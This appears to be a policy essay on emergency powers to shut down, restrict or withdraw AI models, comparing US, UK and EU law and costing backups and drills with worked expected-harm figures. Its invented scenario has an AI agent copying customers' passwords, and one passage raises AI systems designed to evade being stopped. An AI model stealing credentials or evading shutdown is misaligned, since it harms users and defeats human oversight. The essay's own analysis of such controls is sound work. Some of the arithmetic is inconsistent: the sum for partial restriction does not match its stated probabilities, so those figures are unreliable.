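The government had not ruled out new powers. A week earlier, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. On 19 October the government proposed its own amendment to help it find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Detailed regulations and a consultation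 would follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. But a power to test models would at least make ministers less reliant on what providers tell them.

The main bill passed the Commons on 16 June and reached committee stage in the Lords in September, as UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) records.

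Since August 2026, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict, withdraw or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask for measures that reduce the risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. It may discuss the problem with the provider first and make the provider's promises binding.

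The Commission can act before an incident, and it can reasonably consider how many hospitals use the model when deciding what is "appropriate". But Article 93 sets no timetable for an emergency, and an evaluation followed by talks would probably take far longer than one evening.

For AI systems, the Act distinguishes withdrawal, which prevents further supply, from recall, which takes a system out of use where customers already have it. If officials applied the same distinction to models, they could stop new customers from signing up while existing ones prepared to leave. Dependence would then stop growing, or at least grow more slowly, while officials investigated.

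| | US bill | UK amendment NC12 | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In a House committee | The government opposes the idea | In force |
| What must officials establish? | A covered incident has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has contributed to a compromise posing a catastrophic risk | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Which measures can they order? | Any proportionate action, up to a shutdown | Shutdown of a system or data centre | Risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
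| Does the text require exercises? | No | Yes, for data centre operators | No |

### Restricting part of a model

In the invented emergency, the model copied passwords while working as an agent on customers' computers. The provider could turn off the agent feature and let the model keep sorting referrals and answering phone calls. Suppose this causes 1 unit of harm through ordinary disruption, has a 1 percent chance of causing a cascade that does 300 units of harm, and removes 80 percent of the danger. The expected harm is 1 + 3 + 0.2 × 30, or 10 units, compared with 20 for a full switch-off and 30 for leaving everything on.

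At the best guesses, the restriction is better than a full switch-off if it removes more than about 47 percent of the danger. That threshold rises to 84 percent if the chance of serious harm is 10 percent instead of 3 percent. A partial measure is therefore most attractive when investigators have a good idea of which feature is dangerous, and a poor choice when they know only that something is wrong with the model.

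The provider could also withdraw the model from some customers before others. Those with a working backup could lose it that evening, while hospitals kept it for two more days under closer supervision. The US bill lists suspending accounts or kinds of use that pose a risk, but doesn't mention sparing the customers that would suffer most from losing the service. Officials would need to know who those customers were to spare them.

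A government could also warn users and let each organisation decide whether to turn the model off. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends that organisations keep a way to "pull the plug" on their own AI agents, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. A hospital knows better than a minister how long it can manage without the model. But leaving the model on may also harm others, for instance if criminals use the hospital's passwords to attack someone else, so some organisations would probably wait too long.

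All these measures depend on the model staying within its restrictions. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Turning off one feature would be little protection against such a system.

### Backup models and manual procedures

A weaker but safer model is the easiest backup for many organisations. Anthropic used one for some cybersecurity questions when it restored Fable 5. Doing this for every request would require the provider to keep the older model ready to run, and customers to check beforehand that their software worked with it. The provider could run it on the computers the withdrawn model had used, so it might have enough capacity for everyone, while a rival suddenly taking on all those customers might not.

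An older model may be too weak for some of the work, and a cloud failure could take it down too. For essential services, regulators could require operators to prove that their staff can do the job without any AI. A water company might turn off its AI system for one shift while engineers stood by to restore it. Staff would run the plant by hand, and observers would note what went wrong and how long the staff could have continued. A written plan is not enough, because the people who know how to carry it out may leave. At Colonial Pipeline, many of those who knew how to run the pipeline manually had retired.

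Another advantage of this kind of preparation is that Britain can require it of its own power stations, even though no British law can stop an American official from switching off an American model. *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, published by NEPIC, an industry group in north-east England, notes that the June order cut Britain off from Anthropic's new models without warning.

Backups matter most to a minister who fears a cascade. Suppose tests show that backups have cut the chance of a cascade from 5 percent to 0.5 percent and narrowed the plausible range from 0–20 percent to 0–2 percent.

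| | Without tested backups | With tested backups |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of switching off, best guess for a cascade | 20 | 6.5 |
| Cost of switching off, worst case for a cascade | 65 | 11 |
| Cost of leaving the model on, best guess | 30 | 30 |
| Chance of harm from the model that justifies switching off, even in the worst case for a cascade | Above 6.5 percent | Above 1.1 percent |

A minister who was pessimistic only about the cascade would leave the model on if there were no backups. Having backups would lead the same minister to switch it off, because 11 is less than 30. The minister's pessimism is still one-sided, but it no longer changes the decision.

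The upper end of the range matters most here. If the worst plausible chance of a cascade fell only from 20 to 10 percent, switching off would still appear to cause a loss of 35, so the minister would leave the model on. The minister would switch it off only if that chance fell below about 8 percent. Drills help by showing organisations what to fix and giving officials a reason to stop assuming the worst.

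Even with backups, switching the model off isn't always the better choice. If the best guess for the chance of harm from the model were 0.5 percent, the expected loss from leaving it on would be 5, less than the 6.5 from switching it off. A minister who switched it off anyway would be making a mistake, but a much smaller one than before.

### When backups fail

A written submission to the UK Parliament on the cyber bill warned that organisations often have continuity plans they have never tested from start to finish, particularly for the loss of a supplier's support. If officials count such plans as backups, they will underestimate the chance of a cascade and switch the model off too readily.

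Even imperfect backups are useful, however. Suppose they have a 20 percent chance of failing, and the worst plausible chance of a cascade returns to 20 percent if they do. The overall worst-case chance is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20, or 5.6 percent, and switching off costs about 22, which is still less than 30. The minister would leave the model on only if the backups had more than about a 35 percent chance of failing, and realistic drills should be able to detect a failure rate that high.

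An older model may also have the same flaw as the new one, because developers reuse data, code and training methods. In the invented emergency, the provider blames a faulty update. If that is correct, an earlier version should be safe. Otherwise, the provider might move every customer from one dangerous model to another.

If there is a 30 percent chance that the older model is just as dangerous, the expected loss from moving everyone to it is 6.5 + 0.3 × 30, or 15.5, which is still lower than the expected loss from leaving the new model on. The case for the move would be stronger if investigators first tested the older model for the same fault. For the most critical work, a manual procedure or a model from another developer would be safer, though two developers can make the same mistake.

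Backups cost money every year, even if the emergency never comes. With a 5 percent chance of an emergency like this one each year, tested backups would save an average of about 0.7 units a year if the minister would have switched the model off anyway, and about 1.2 if the minister would otherwise have left it on for fear of a cascade. Backups are worthwhile only if they cost less per year than these savings, not counting what they save in ordinary outages.

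Companies will probably prepare too little if left to themselves, because a company pays for its own drills while its customers and suppliers get much of the benefit. This is a reason to legally require preparation for services that many others depend on. Another submission on the British bill, published by UK Parliament, listed a requirement for operational continuity among its most urgent proposals. The same duty would make little sense for a small firm that uses AI to write advertisements.

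### Misuse of the power

Critics also worry that officials will use a shutdown power by mistake or for political reasons. Charles (2026) warns in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* that the American bill would let the government shut down AI technology "on a whim". This is exaggerated, because the Secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred. But the bill defines an incident broadly, the first appeal goes to the official who gave the order, and the order stays in force during the appeal. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is a good reason to take this worry seriously.

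Good backups could even make it more tempting for officials to misuse shutdown powers. If a switch-off barely affects hospitals, fewer people will complain when officials order one, and the provider will bear most of the loss.

Defenders can reply that officials already have cruder powers. Lieu argues that the government had to improvise with an export law in June because it had no procedure for an AI emergency. A dedicated law could set clearer limits, but the American bill would need stronger limits, such as having an order expire after a few days unless a court extended it. The British amendment would also let the High Court award compensation in some cases, which would give ministers a financial reason to be careful.

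An attacker who took control of a shutdown mechanism could stop the model everywhere at once, or force organisations onto an older model that was easier to attack. Providers can already withdraw their models within hours, so part of this risk exists without any new law. A government power to order shutdowns adds the risk that a provider will obey a forged order. The British amendment would require secure communication channels for this reason. Providers could also insist that two officials in separate offices confirm an order, though this would cause some delay in a real emergency. If a provider still obeyed a forged order, the expected cost in the example would be 6.5 units with tested backups and 20 without them.
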